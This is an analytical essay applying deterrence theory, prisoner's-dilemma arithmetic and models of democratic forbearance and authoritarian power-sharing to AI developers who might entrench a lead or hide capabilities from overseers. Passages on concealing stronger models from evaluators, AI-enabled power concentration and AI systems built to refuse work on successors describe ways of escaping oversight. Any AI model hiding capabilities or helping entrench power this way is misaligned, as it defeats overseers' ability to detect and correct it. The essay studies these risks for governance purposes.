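# Mutual deterrence among AI developers and overseers against entrenchment and hidden capability

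## What is to be deterred, and how a threat can restrain

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect a response that would harm them more than the act would benefit them. Strategists developed most of the theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but it applies more generally. The Center on Law and Security (2015), a research centre at New York University, defines deterrence as influencing an adversary's "cost/benefit calculations" so that they don't do something unwanted. By that definition, a parking fine and the prospect of losing an ally are both deterrents. Policy researchers now ask whether fear of a response can also restrain whoever leads in artificial intelligence (AI).

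Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists what the first to build it could plausibly gain: influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. An actor that has gained these advantages, or is close to gaining them, may want to make sure it keeps them and may want to hide its progress.

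Entrenchment is an incumbent's use of a present advantage to make losing it later unlikely. The incumbent is whoever now holds the advantage, such as a governing party, a ruler, or a leading AI company or state. Suppose a company sells AI services to most of a government's ministries and writes the contracts so that leaving would halt the ministries' work for a year. A competitor may then build a better model and still win no customers, and the officials who ought to regulate the company cannot risk offending it. For a state, the closest thing to a real case is American technology policy. Abraham and colleagues recount that successive administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions partly to promote innovation at home and partly to keep critical inputs from strategic competitors. China and the European Union have launched similar initiatives. It is debatable whether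 such controls amount to entrenchment. They do if they ensure that a rival never catches up, but a two-year delay is only hard-nosed competition, and an outsider may be unable to tell for a long time which one the controls will produce.

Concealment of capability is developing or holding AI systems stronger than rivals or overseers believe to exist. A company might train a model far better than anything it sells, use it in the company's own research, and show outside evaluators last year's model. A state might announce a slow and careful programme while a military laboratory runs a fast one. Concealment can serve entrenchment by hiding a lead until nobody can do much about it, but the two are hard to deter for different reasons. Entrenchment is often easy to see, because contracts, laws and export rules are mostly public, but it becomes steadily harder to punish. The difficulty with a hidden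 model is finding it, after which punishment may be easy.

Punishment could come from rivals, coalition partners or overseers. A rival company can cut its prices, hire away staff, complain to a regulator or speed up its own work. A rival state can do much more, from sanctions to sabotage. A coalition partner, such as the firm that rents a developer its computers or the ally that supplies a state with chip-making equipment, can withdraw support that the leader needs. Overseers are bodies with authority over an AI developer or access to it, such as a government, a board or an outside evaluator. Those who know the most may not be the ones most able to punish. An evaluator may know exactly what a model can do but have no power beyond publishing a report, while a foreign government with strong means of retaliation may have little evidence except satellite pictures and records of chip sales.

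### Punishment and denial

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which leaves the act possible but makes its aftermath painful. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* gives a military example, in which forces that can quickly reinforce a threatened area signal denial and extra strike forces signal punishment. In the ministries' case, a government practises denial if it keeps a second supplier ready to take over the work, because the restrictive contracts then no longer lock anyone in. It relies on punishment if it threatens to bar the company from all future public business.

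A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, treats denial as raising the chance of defeating an aggressor and punishment as raising the aggressor's costs. In a simplified version of that idea, let *g* be what the actor gains if the act succeeds and *s* the chance that it succeeds. Let *L* be the loss that punishment inflicts and *d* the chance that punishment arrives. The act does not pay if

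*s* × *g* < *d* × *L*.

Denial works by lowering *s*, and the threat of punishment works through *d* and *L*. If, for illustration, success would bring 10 and has an even chance, the act is worth 5. A punishment of 20 then deters only if *d*, its chance of arriving, exceeds 0.25. Much of the argument about AI is over *d*, which is the product of the chances that somebody notices, that somebody identifies the culprit, and that somebody then acts. If those chances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, *d* is 0.36 and the expected punishment is 7.2, which is enough to deter. If the chance of noticing falls to 0.5, the expected punishment is 4.5 and the threat fails, although the punishment is as severe as before.

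Punishment can be more than a fallback for when denial is impossible. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005*, Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to work out the theory of threats, showed that a party may gain more from being able to retaliate than from being able to resist an attack.

### What a threat needs

A threat of punishment restrains an actor when others can see the act and attribute it to the actor, the punishment would hurt, the threatener will carry it out, and the actor will be left alone if it holds back.

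Detecting hidden activity does not always reveal who is responsible. A government may learn that somebody has bought a hundred thousand advanced chips through shell companies but have no idea who. It can then punish the wrong party or nobody, and neither does much to discourage the real buyer.

How much a response hurts an actor depends on what the actor fears and wants. NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018) summarises a talk by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, who identified twelve variables that govern success in deterring aggression between states. He grouped them under three questions: how motivated the aggressor is, whether the defender is clear about what it forbids and how it would respond, and whether the aggressor finds the threats credible and intimidating. Motivation seems to matter most. According to the World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between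 countries* (2018), weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, but large-scale aggression tends to be a last resort driven by intense fear and is seldom opportunistic. If AI developers resemble states in this respect, those driven by fear may be hard to deter. A large enough fine should deter a company that hides a model to raise its share price, but a government that hides one because it expects ruin if its enemy gets ahead has already accepted worse risks than most punishments could add. Clarity is also difficult, because a defender has to say in advance where a legitimate lead stops and entrenchment begins.

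Whether the threatener will act depends on whether the threat is a credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that will be in the actor's interest to carry out when the time comes. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev applies the same test to threats of war, which must be in one's interest to carry out if the opponent refuses to comply. Many threats fail this test because punishment comes too late to prevent the forbidden act and usually hurts the punisher too.

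Schelling begins *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, by contrasting two American threats. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that they would defend France. A threat to defend one's own territory is believable even if nobody states it, but a threat to defend an ally has to be made believable, and Schelling recommends doing this by removing one's own alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy must consider what it will do with no way back rather than what it would prefer. An AI regulator could try something similar with a law that automatically suspends a developer's licence once inspectors find an undeclared model, leaving no official free to relent.

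Schelling also noticed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as the target, provided the target believes it. But he feared the Soviets would expect the Americans to think it over and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance". A company has reason to expect the same from a government that depends on its AI for tax collection or air defence. However, the Academy credits Schelling with finding that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation.

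Leaving a restrained actor alone is the requirement that people forget most easily. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the chapter before, insists that pain must appear to depend on the victim's behaviour: a threat to hurt him if he disobeys needs a matching assurance, perhaps an unspoken one, that he will not suffer if he obeys. The arithmetic bears this out. Let *r* be the chance that the actor suffers the same punishment even if it behaves. Misbehaviour then adds only *d* − *r* to its risk, and the condition becomes

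*s* × *g* < (*d* − *r*) × *L*.

In the earlier example, *d* was 0.36 and deterrence held. If the innocent also face a 0.15 risk of being punished, the extra expected punishment for the guilty drops from 7.2 to 4.2. That is less than the 5 that the act is worth, so deterrence fails. A leading developer that expects sabotage whatever it does has good reason to hurry.

### The prisoner's dilemma and permanent retaliation

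So far, one side has made the threats and the other has been tempted, but rivals of similar strength are each in both positions at once. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to betray the other. In the version below, two AI developers have an understanding that both will hold back, and each chooses whether to hold back or cheat. The first number in each cell is the payoff to developer A.

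| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the payoffs T (the temptation to cheat alone, here 5), R (the reward for mutual restraint, 3), P (the punishment for mutual cheating, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). If B holds back, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by restraint. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by restraint. The same is true for B, so each does better to cheat whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 each instead of the 3 they would have got by both holding back.

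A race to AGI need not have this shape. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, but if either country accelerates, both lose *c* because catastrophe becomes more likely. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) but also incurs the loss *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, each country will be careful as long as it is confident that the other will be. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the dividing line is *c* = 2. The result depends on what the governments believe about *c*. The basic model assumes that they believe the same thing, which is a strong assumption about rivals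 who have not agreed on how dangerous AI is.

A threat cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because there is no later round in which to carry it out. If the two developers face the same choice in round after round, each can threaten the other by adopting the rule that game theorists call grim trigger, which is to hold back until the other cheats and then cheat in every later round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the idea to John Nash, who described the strategy in comments on Flood's draft and pointed out that two players who both use it are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching alone.

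The condition for that takes three lines. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Permanent restraint is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who cheats gets T once and P in every round afterwards:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

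δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, that comes to (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At 0.5, restraint and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating 9; at 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

δ measures how much the future counts. It can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A leader who expects to lose office next year has a low δ, and so does a company that expects the contest to be over by then. Slow responses also lower δ, because a round is the time it takes one side to respond to the other.

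The patience threshold also depends on the payoffs. If cheating alone brought 20 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.89, and if mutual cheating brought 2 instead of 1, it would rise to about 0.67. Deterrence by permanent retaliation is therefore weakest where the gain from cheating alone is very large or the breakdown of restraint is not so bad. The threat is still credible, because once both sides are cheating, neither can do better by holding back alone (0 against 1), and so neither has to act against its own interest to keep the punishment going.

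Under this rule, a single false alarm also ends restraint for good. The best-known alternative, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last, so a cheater who stops can earn forgiveness. It won both computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But a rival can alternate between cheating and holding back, and with these payoffs tit for tat deters that only if δ is at least two thirds. A high δ does not guarantee restraint under either rule, because permanent cheating on both sides remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Two developers who start out expecting each other to cheat can therefore keep cheating indefinitely.

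In theory, the threat of future punishment cannot sustain cooperation if both players know which round is last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both cheat in it. Knowing this, both cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, people cheat less than the theory predicts and treat a long game with a fixed end much like one without. AI weakens the threat further, because rivals may not see the cheating and AGI may end the game before they can respond.

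Three camps disagree about whether threats can restrain AI developers. The first argues that rival states' threats of sabotage are enough, because no state would try to gain dominance if it expected the others to wreck the attempt. Proponents call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The second replies that these threats are not credible. The third argues that restraint requires verification, meaning checks that let each party confirm that the other is keeping to agreed limits. The camps disagree about whether anyone can detect a secret advance in time, whether anyone can still punish an actor that has gained dominance, and whether companies, which have no lawful means of force, can deter one another.

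## How fear of retaliation restrains a governing party

The two developers in the prisoner's dilemma choose at the same moment and can hurt each other equally. A governing party and its opposition are less evenly placed, because the governing party can already change the rules in its own favour, while the opposition must first win office. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, in *Democracy by Deterrence*, argue that parties in office still leave legal advantages unused because each party fears what the other would do when its turn came. The result is forbearance, which means declining to use an available advantage on the expectation that the other side will decline too.

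Democracies today seldom end in a coup, as Helmke and colleagues point out. More often, an incumbent tilts the electoral rules in its own favor by redrawing districts or changing who may vote. A constitution forbids some of these moves, but its drafters could not foresee them all, and a party can exploit the gaps without breaking the law.

### The game between two parties

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of formal models of how elected leaders remove the checks on themselves, sets out a compact version of the game. Two parties, A and B, each have an even chance of holding office in every period as long as both leave the rules alone. The party in office moves first and either leaves the rules alone or tilts them in its own favor. If A tilts them while in office, its chance of keeping office rises from 1/2 to ϕ<sub>A</sub>, a number between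 1/2 and 1. If B tilts them while in office, its chance rises from 1/2 to 1 − ϕ<sub>B</sub>, where ϕ<sub>B</sub> lies between 0 and 1/2. One of them then wins office, and the same choice repeats.

Both parties follow grim trigger, so after a single tilt by either, both tilt whenever they hold office.

The terms ϕ<sub>A</sub> and ϕ<sub>B</sub> represent how far each party may legally tilt, limits that Helmke and colleagues call legal bounds. Once forbearance breaks down, each party will go as far as its bound allows, so the bounds determine what both sides then get, called the reversion point. The bounds therefore matter even while neither party is near them, because they cap what a party can take by cheating and determine how much the victim can take back later.

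Grillo and colleagues give two conditions for forbearance to hold. Both parties' ability to tilt must be small, with ϕ<sub>A</sub> and 1 − ϕ<sub>B</sub> close to 1/2, or the temptation to tilt becomes too strong. The two abilities must also be close to each other, so that each party's threat to retaliate is believable. If A can tilt a great deal and B hardly at all, A has little to fear from B's retaliation.

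As the first condition implies, harsher retaliation does not necessarily deter better. Wider bounds let the victim retaliate more harshly, but they also let the cheating party gain more, and that gain comes before the retaliation.

### An example with numbers

The following example illustrates the logic and is not Helmke and colleagues' own model. Suppose that office is worth 1 in each period and opposition is worth nothing. Both parties weight the next period at δ = 0.9. Let *p* be the chance that whoever holds office keeps it, *V* the present value of being in office and *W* the present value of being out. Then

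*V* = 1 + δ[*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*]

*W* = δ[(1 − *p*)*V* + *pW*].

Adding the two lines gives *V* + *W* = 1 / (1 − δ), which is 10. Subtracting them gives *V* − *W* = 1 / (1 − δ(2*p* − 1)).

Under forbearance *p* is 0.5, so the difference is 1 and the incumbent's position is worth 5.50. If both parties tilt the rules to raise *p* to 0.7 whenever they are in office, the difference grows to about 1.56 and the incumbent's position is worth 5.78. The incumbent gains even though its rival tilts the rules just as far when it takes office. The two parties always share a total of 10, and the incumbent tilts first, so retaliation takes back only part of its gain.

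Something else must therefore deter open conflict, perhaps the expense of endless lawsuits or the loss of public trust in whoever wins. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, write that politicians want rules that favour them but do not necessarily want to set off a "democratic death spiral". Suppose that the spiral lowers each side's payoff by a fixed amount in every period, starting with the present one. Over the whole future, the losses add up to ten times that amount, and they must outweigh a gain of 0.28. A loss of slightly more than 0.028 a period is enough, which is less than 3% of what office is worth.

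The calculation changes if the incumbent's party can still tilt to 0.7 but its rival has less room.

| The rival, once in office, can tilt to | Present incumbent's value in open conflict | Cost per period needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.78 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 6.30 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 (it cannot tilt) | 6.71 | 0.121 |

The necessary cost more than quadruples between the first row and the last, although the incumbent's own powers stay the same. A dislike of conflict that would easily restrain two equal parties may not restrain the stronger of two unequal ones. The weaker party needs no deterring. If it cannot tilt at all, holding office is worth 4.51 to it in open conflict and 5.50 under forbearance, so it prefers forbearance even when it governs. Helmke and Paine make the same point about the United States, where either party can end forbearance on its own.

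Patience helps sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it helps only if the parties are evenly matched. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the cost needed in the first row falls to about 0.003, while the cost in the last row stays at about 0.12. A very patient party cares mainly about how much of the future it will spend in office. That share is still half if both sides tilt equally, but it rises to five eighths for a party that is the only one able to tilt, and this remains attractive however patient the party is.

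### The American evidence

The American constitution names no parties, but it can still give one more room than the other to tilt elections. Helmke and colleagues trace this inequality to a combination of two facts. Some social groups are more exposed than others to the lawful ways of doing this, and in recent decades those groups have sorted heavily into one party. A legislature cannot lawfully single out people for their party, race or income, but it can demand photo identification at the polls or bar former felons from voting, and these rules fall hardest on minorities and poorer people. In the University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger explains that if race did not predict party so well, Republicans would expect to gain less from such rules and deterrence would work better.

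Gerrymandering is the drawing of district boundaries to favour a party, and it depends on where voters live. The constitution sets the number of House seats for each state but does not say how to divide the state into districts. Supreme Court rulings from the 1960s require districts of equal population, which still leaves politicians plenty of freedom. In an invented state with 250 Democrats and 250 Republicans in five districts of 100, a Republican map-maker could put 90 Democrats from the city into one district with 10 Republicans, then split the remaining voters so that each of the other four districts has 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats. Republicans would then win four of the five seats with half the votes. A Democratic map-maker would find it much harder to do something similar, because it would mean spreading a compact city across several districts.

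According to Helmke and Paine, congressional maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s, and both parties mostly made voting easier. After the 2010 census, Republican legislatures began to gerrymander aggressively and passed more photo identification laws, and in 2020 they often tried to restrict postal voting. Helmke and colleagues combined and extended state-level data to show that, over this period, the legal opportunities open to each party grew more unequal and the parties' strategies diverged.

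The Democrats had two possible responses, and Helmke and Paine argue that both ran into obstacles. The first was to retaliate in kind. After the 2020 census, Democrats tried harder to gerrymander the states they controlled, but court challenges and the concentration of their voters in cities limited what they could achieve. The second was to stop both parties from gerrymandering. In 2019 and 2021, the Democratic House passed versions of HR1, a bill that would have required an independent districting commission in every state. But the checks and balances that should have corrected a bias in one institution were biased the same way. The bill failed in the Senate, where Republicans benefit from small states having as many seats as large ones. Had it passed, it would have faced a Supreme Court with a Republican supermajority.

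This evidence fits the theory well, but it comes from one country, and two trends that rise together may have a common cause. Helmke and colleagues do not claim to rule out other mechanisms. Grillo and colleagues describe a rival mechanism from a 2020 model by the political scientist Milan Svolik, in which voters with extreme views tolerate manipulation by the party that gives them the policies they want. Polarisation alone can then produce tilting, with no change in anyone's power to retaliate. But we would expect polarisation alone to increase tilting by both parties, so the one-sidedness of the tilting is better evidence for the deterrence account than its timing is.

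The fight over judges fits this account less well. In 2013 Senate Democrats abolished the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, for nominees to the lower federal courts. Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Either party could do this whenever it had a Senate majority, so the legal bounds were roughly equal, but forbearance still collapsed. The Democrats also moved first, although they had less to gain from a general breakdown. Helmke and Paine see the court battles as a spillover from institutions that already favoured Republicans. That explains the Republicans' conduct better than the Democrats' first step. Their essay also dates from July 2022, so it covers only the start of the post-2020 round of redistricting.

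Helmke and colleagues limit their theory to countries where politicians are highly faithful to an established constitution, but the constitution leaves them considerable room to tilt elections in their favor. The United States meets both conditions. A coup or a refusal to hold elections is almost inconceivable, according to the University of Rochester's account of the research, but state politicians have wide discretion over voting rules and there is no national elections commission. If politicians ignored the courts, legal limits would no longer determine what happens after restraint between the parties breaks down.

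### When the parties could ignore the law

Earlier theories start from the possibility of force. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that democracy has to be self-enforcing. Nobody stands above a country to make its ruler hold elections, so every group strong enough to overthrow the system must expect to do better by keeping it. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, puts the idea into a formula. Let the rich win elections with probability *p*<sub>R</sub> and win a fight for permanent power with probability *q*<sub>R</sub>, and let α be the share of the spoils that fighting would destroy. Both the rich and the poor prefer elections if

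(1 − α)*q*<sub>R</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>R</sub> ≤ (1 − α)*q*<sub>R</sub> + α.

Suppose the rich control the army and would win a fight nine times in ten, but fighting would destroy a fifth of the spoils. They will accept elections only if they win at least 72% of them. If fighting would destroy half the spoils, winning 45% is enough, so evenly matched elections become stable.

By this reasoning, fair rules are safe only if neither side has much better prospects outside them. Helmke and Paine draw a similar conclusion about constitutions that deliberately favour a minority. Such provisions can make a country more stable when the minority could otherwise seize power by force. They cite work on Chile, where these provisions helped to persuade the dictator Augusto Pinochet to leave office. They argue that seizing power by force is not viable in the United States today, so a built-in advantage does not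 add stability and instead tempts the favoured party to press it further.

In another tradition, the public does the retaliating. In a 1997 model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, and only a joint challenge can stop it. Each group defends the other because it expects to be next if their alliance breaks. Fearon extends this to any number of citizens, who can depose the ruler if enough of them protest. Suppose the ruler divides an amount *v* in every period and is supposed to give the citizens a total of *X*. If it keeps everything once, it gets *v* and then loses power. If it gives them *X* every period, its total is worth (*v* − *X*) / (1 − δ), where δ is the value it places on the next period relative to the current one. Sharing is at least as good for the ruler only if *X* is no more than δ*v*, so with δ at 0.9 the citizens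 have to leave it at least a tenth of *v* for the threat of removal to restrain it.

In Fearon's model, citizens have trouble knowing when to act because each sees only how the ruler has treated them personally, and protesting alone is useless. Regular elections help because everyone notices if one isn't held and knows that everyone else has noticed. Fearon criticises Przeworski's model for leaving this out, since a coin toss could replace the election in that model. The same is true of the game in *Democracy by Deterrence*, where an election is simply a chance that the parties change places. This weakens the game as an explanation of democracy but makes it easier to apply to contests without elections.

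### Applying the model to AI developers

Nobody seems to have applied *Democracy by Deterrence* to AI developers in print, so the comparison that follows is an inference. For it to hold, the AI case needs counterparts to alternation in office, legal bounds, and the unequal exposure that sorting produced in the United States.

The lead in AI can pass from one developer to another, much as power alternates between parties. The company with the best model could write contracts its customers cannot escape, or press for licensing rules that only it can meet. If it expects to be second in two years, it has reason to hold back, because the next leader could use the same contracts and rules against it. However, a lead has no fixed term. Grillo and colleagues report a 2021 model by the political scientist Michael Miller in which an incumbent is least likely to grab power when the next contest is open.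 An incumbent that is nearly certain to lose can keep power only by grabbing it. On that reasoning, a developer that can see a rival about to overtake it is more dangerous than one in a close race.

Competition law, licence conditions and procurement rules could serve as the legal bounds. In the American case, such bounds matter because politicians obey them and cannot easily change them. Neither condition can be taken for granted with AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that AI companies will grow in political power and lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own systems to sway public opinion. A company that succeeds loosens the legal bounds on itself while it leads. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI systems internally, suggests that companies may acquire capabilities associated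 with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face. If a company could defy its government, the reversion point would depend on who would win a fight, as Przeworski asks, rather than on the company's licence or what the law permits.

States have no common court. *The Closing Window* argues that restraint would have to be global and internationally verifiable, because states will probably accept prolonged limits only if they are confident that their rivals are accepting them too. Until there is an agreement of that kind, each state is limited only by what it can do.

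Another possibility is to build the bound into the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help it "trample" other countries. In terms of the game, this would lower the leader's ability to tilt instead of raising the rival's ability to retaliate. But AI systems help build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can steer AI behaviour reliably across many generations. It also notes that the method would probably suppress developers' ability to change a system's goals, which many regard as necessary for preventing accidents, and could lock in malicious principles as easily as good ones.

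The point about unequal exposure may be the easiest to apply to AI. A law that let any chip owner cut off a customer at a month's notice would treat every developer alike on paper. If developer A rents chips from B while B relies on A's software, each can hurt the other, so both have reason to be careful. But if B owns the chips, the software and most of the government contracts, only A is exposed. This imbalance can arise without anyone rewriting the law in B's favour, just as no one rewrote the American constitution in favour of the Republicans. A regulator who wanted mutual deterrence would have to consider who could actually use the rules against whom, not just how they are worded.

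AI might also weaken the public's ability to retaliate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments depend on soldiers and police who may refuse orders, and that the prospect of unrest keeps governments responsive. Automated security forces would not refuse, and a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down protests before they had any effect. In Fearon's model, this would mean raising both the cost of protest and the number of protesters needed, until the ruler could safely keep everything.

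### If the lead is never lost

Both Helmke and colleagues' game and the numerical example assume that the party out of office will get back in, which may not hold in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that feedback loops in AI development could give some actors a large lead in capabilities, and that the resulting power would probably reinforce itself. Zhaotian Luo and Przeworski model a similar process without AI. In their model, which Grillo and colleagues review, an incumbent accumulates small electoral advantages until voters can hardly remove it.

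In the example, if tilting raises the incumbent's chance of keeping office to 0.9 instead of 0.7, the loss from conflict must be 0.13 a period to deter tilting when the rival could do the same, and 0.31 when the rival could not. Equal powers therefore still help a good deal. If tilting raises the chance to 1, the incumbent's position is worth 10 and the necessary loss is 0.45, whether or not the rival has equal powers, because a rival who will never hold office cannot use those powers to retaliate.

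When a party can seize power permanently, patience makes deterrence harder. At δ = 0.99, the penalty needed to deter a permanent seizure rises to almost 0.5, half of everything that office brings, because a patient incumbent puts more value on the long future it would have to itself. Between evenly matched parties that continued to alternate in office, the same patience meant that almost no penalty was needed. The assumption of stable bounds is also likely to fail, since a leader that cannot lose its position can rewrite any rules that still restrict it.

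Przeworski's version of deterrence holds up better when a lead could be permanent, because it doesn't rely on the loser returning to power. In his account, parties already treat a successful seizure of power as permanent, and they hold back because they might lose the fight and because fighting would do damage. For anyone seeking a permanent lead in AI, the threats that matter are therefore those that others can carry out while the attempt is under way and might still fail. These threats can come from an ally whose support the leader still needs, as well as from a rival waiting for its turn in the lead.

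## How allies restrain a leader who gathers power unseen

Few dictators rule alone. A general, a party secretary and a few provincial bosses may each control something the ruler needs, and together they may be able to remove him. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik report in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (2016) that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. Allies have to rely on the threat of removing the ruler because a dictatorship has no independent court to enforce his promises to share power.

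Mutual fear can hold a ruling group together. Gehlbach and colleagues explain a 2008 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, in which any faction stronger than the rest of the group can expel the others and divide the spoils. The survivors may then do the same to each other. Suppose three members have power of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be at the mercy of the stronger, so he refuses and all three stay. If a fourth member has power of 10, the other three have a combined power of 12 and will be safe with one another afterwards, so they expel him. The example roughly matches the fate of Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues eliminated him after Stalin's death. While Stalin was alive, with power of perhaps 20, the group was stable. The other four had a combined power of 22, but Beria had reason not to join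 them because he would have been expelled next, and without him the other three had only 12.

Everyone in that model knows how strong everyone else is. Real allies often find out too late.

### Power taken in small steps

Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) examines a ruler who shares power with allies but can take steps to enlarge his share at their expense. The allies can rebel, but they see his steps only imperfectly. They may not know whether a run of arrests is an honest campaign against corruption or the start of a purge, or whether a new guard unit is there to protect the palace or to watch the generals.

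To illustrate with invented numbers, not Svolik's, suppose the ruler would lose 10 if overthrown and a rebellion succeeds 80% of the time. The allies rebel whenever something alarms them, which happens in 10% of periods even if the ruler does nothing wrong. A bold step, such as dismissing the head of the army, would gain him 2 but raise the chance of an alarm to 60%. That adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or 4, to his expected loss, so he holds back. A small step, such as replacing one colonel, gains him 0.5 and raises the chance of an alarm to 15%. That adds 0.4 to his expected loss, so he takes the step, and four such steps gain him as much as the bold one.

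The allies could try to stop this by rebelling at fainter signs, but they would then rebel more often against a ruler who had done nothing. They cannot avoid such mistakes altogether. If the threat works perfectly and the ruler never takes a step, every alarm is false. Yet if the allies ignored alarms for that reason, a ruler who knew this could start taking steps without risking a rebellion. For the threat to work, they have to be willing to act on evidence that will sometimes be misleading.

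Each step that goes unopposed also makes the next rebellion less likely to succeed, because the replaced colonel's regiment now answers to the ruler. Suppose each small step lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a successful rebellion is worth 10 to the allies, a failed one nothing, and putting up with a grasping ruler 4.5. They will then fight only if their chance of winning exceeds 45%.

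| Small steps taken so far | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Expected loss that another small step adds | Will the allies rebel if alarmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | No |

After four steps the allies would not rebel even if they caught the ruler taking more power. Svolik calls a ruler "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten him, and "established" once he has escaped that threat. A ruler can become established without any dramatic event. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party, a post that looked administrative but gave him influence over appointments, and by the late 1930s he had the power to have his old colleagues executed.

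Frequent false alarms give even an unambitious ruler a reason to gather power in small steps, because he is safe only once his allies can no longer punish him. In the example, an innocent ruler faces an 8% risk of overthrow in each period, or 57% over ten periods. If a failed rebellion leaves everything as it was, a ruler who takes the four small steps faces a 34% risk while taking them and none afterwards.

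Svolik offers the theory to explain why dictators' tenures vary so much. A contested ruler can fall within months, while an established one may rule for thirty years and die of natural causes. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if some rulers were stronger from the start, since the weaker ones would fall early. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would need to know when each ruler gained his power, which the ruler was trying to hide.

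### How councils and parties help, and when they fail

When a ruler gathers power in secret, his allies need a better view of what he is doing. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils provide one. A ruler who must bring appointments and budgets to a monthly council has fewer chances to act without his allies noticing. A cancelled meeting, like a cancelled election in Fearon's model, would alert them all at once.

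Suppose that, in the example, a council raises from 15% to 50% the chance that a small step causes alarm, and cuts false alarms from 10% to 2%. A small step then adds 3.84 to the ruler's expected loss but gains him only 0.5. The council also lowers an innocent ruler's risk of overthrow across ten periods from 57% to 15%, so he may welcome a body that limits him. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) likewise argues that dictators have an interest in credible power sharing because it makes conspiracies and coups less likely. She adds that the bargain is credible only if the party really controls who gets political posts and its members expect it to last.

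Boix and Svolik hold that even with a council, power sharing succeeds only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In the last row of the table, a council that detected every step would change nothing, because the allies would still prefer to submit. This makes it harder to measure how much councils help. Dictatorships with working councils may last longer because the councils prevent misunderstandings, or because the allies were strong enough to insist on a council. Gehlbach and colleagues warn that such doubts affect research on authoritarian institutions generally.

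Institutions may be able to give allies the strength they need to restrain a leader. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over resources. By this test, a defence minister who commands troops is a check on the leader, unlike an adviser who has only a title. But the minister could also use those troops for himself. Paine, who worked with Helmke on deterrence between parties, points out in separate work on authoritarian regimes that sharing power strengthens people who could threaten the ruler. A ruler may therefore reasonably fear that sharing power will help someone stage a coup.

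### Who can restrain the head of an AI developer

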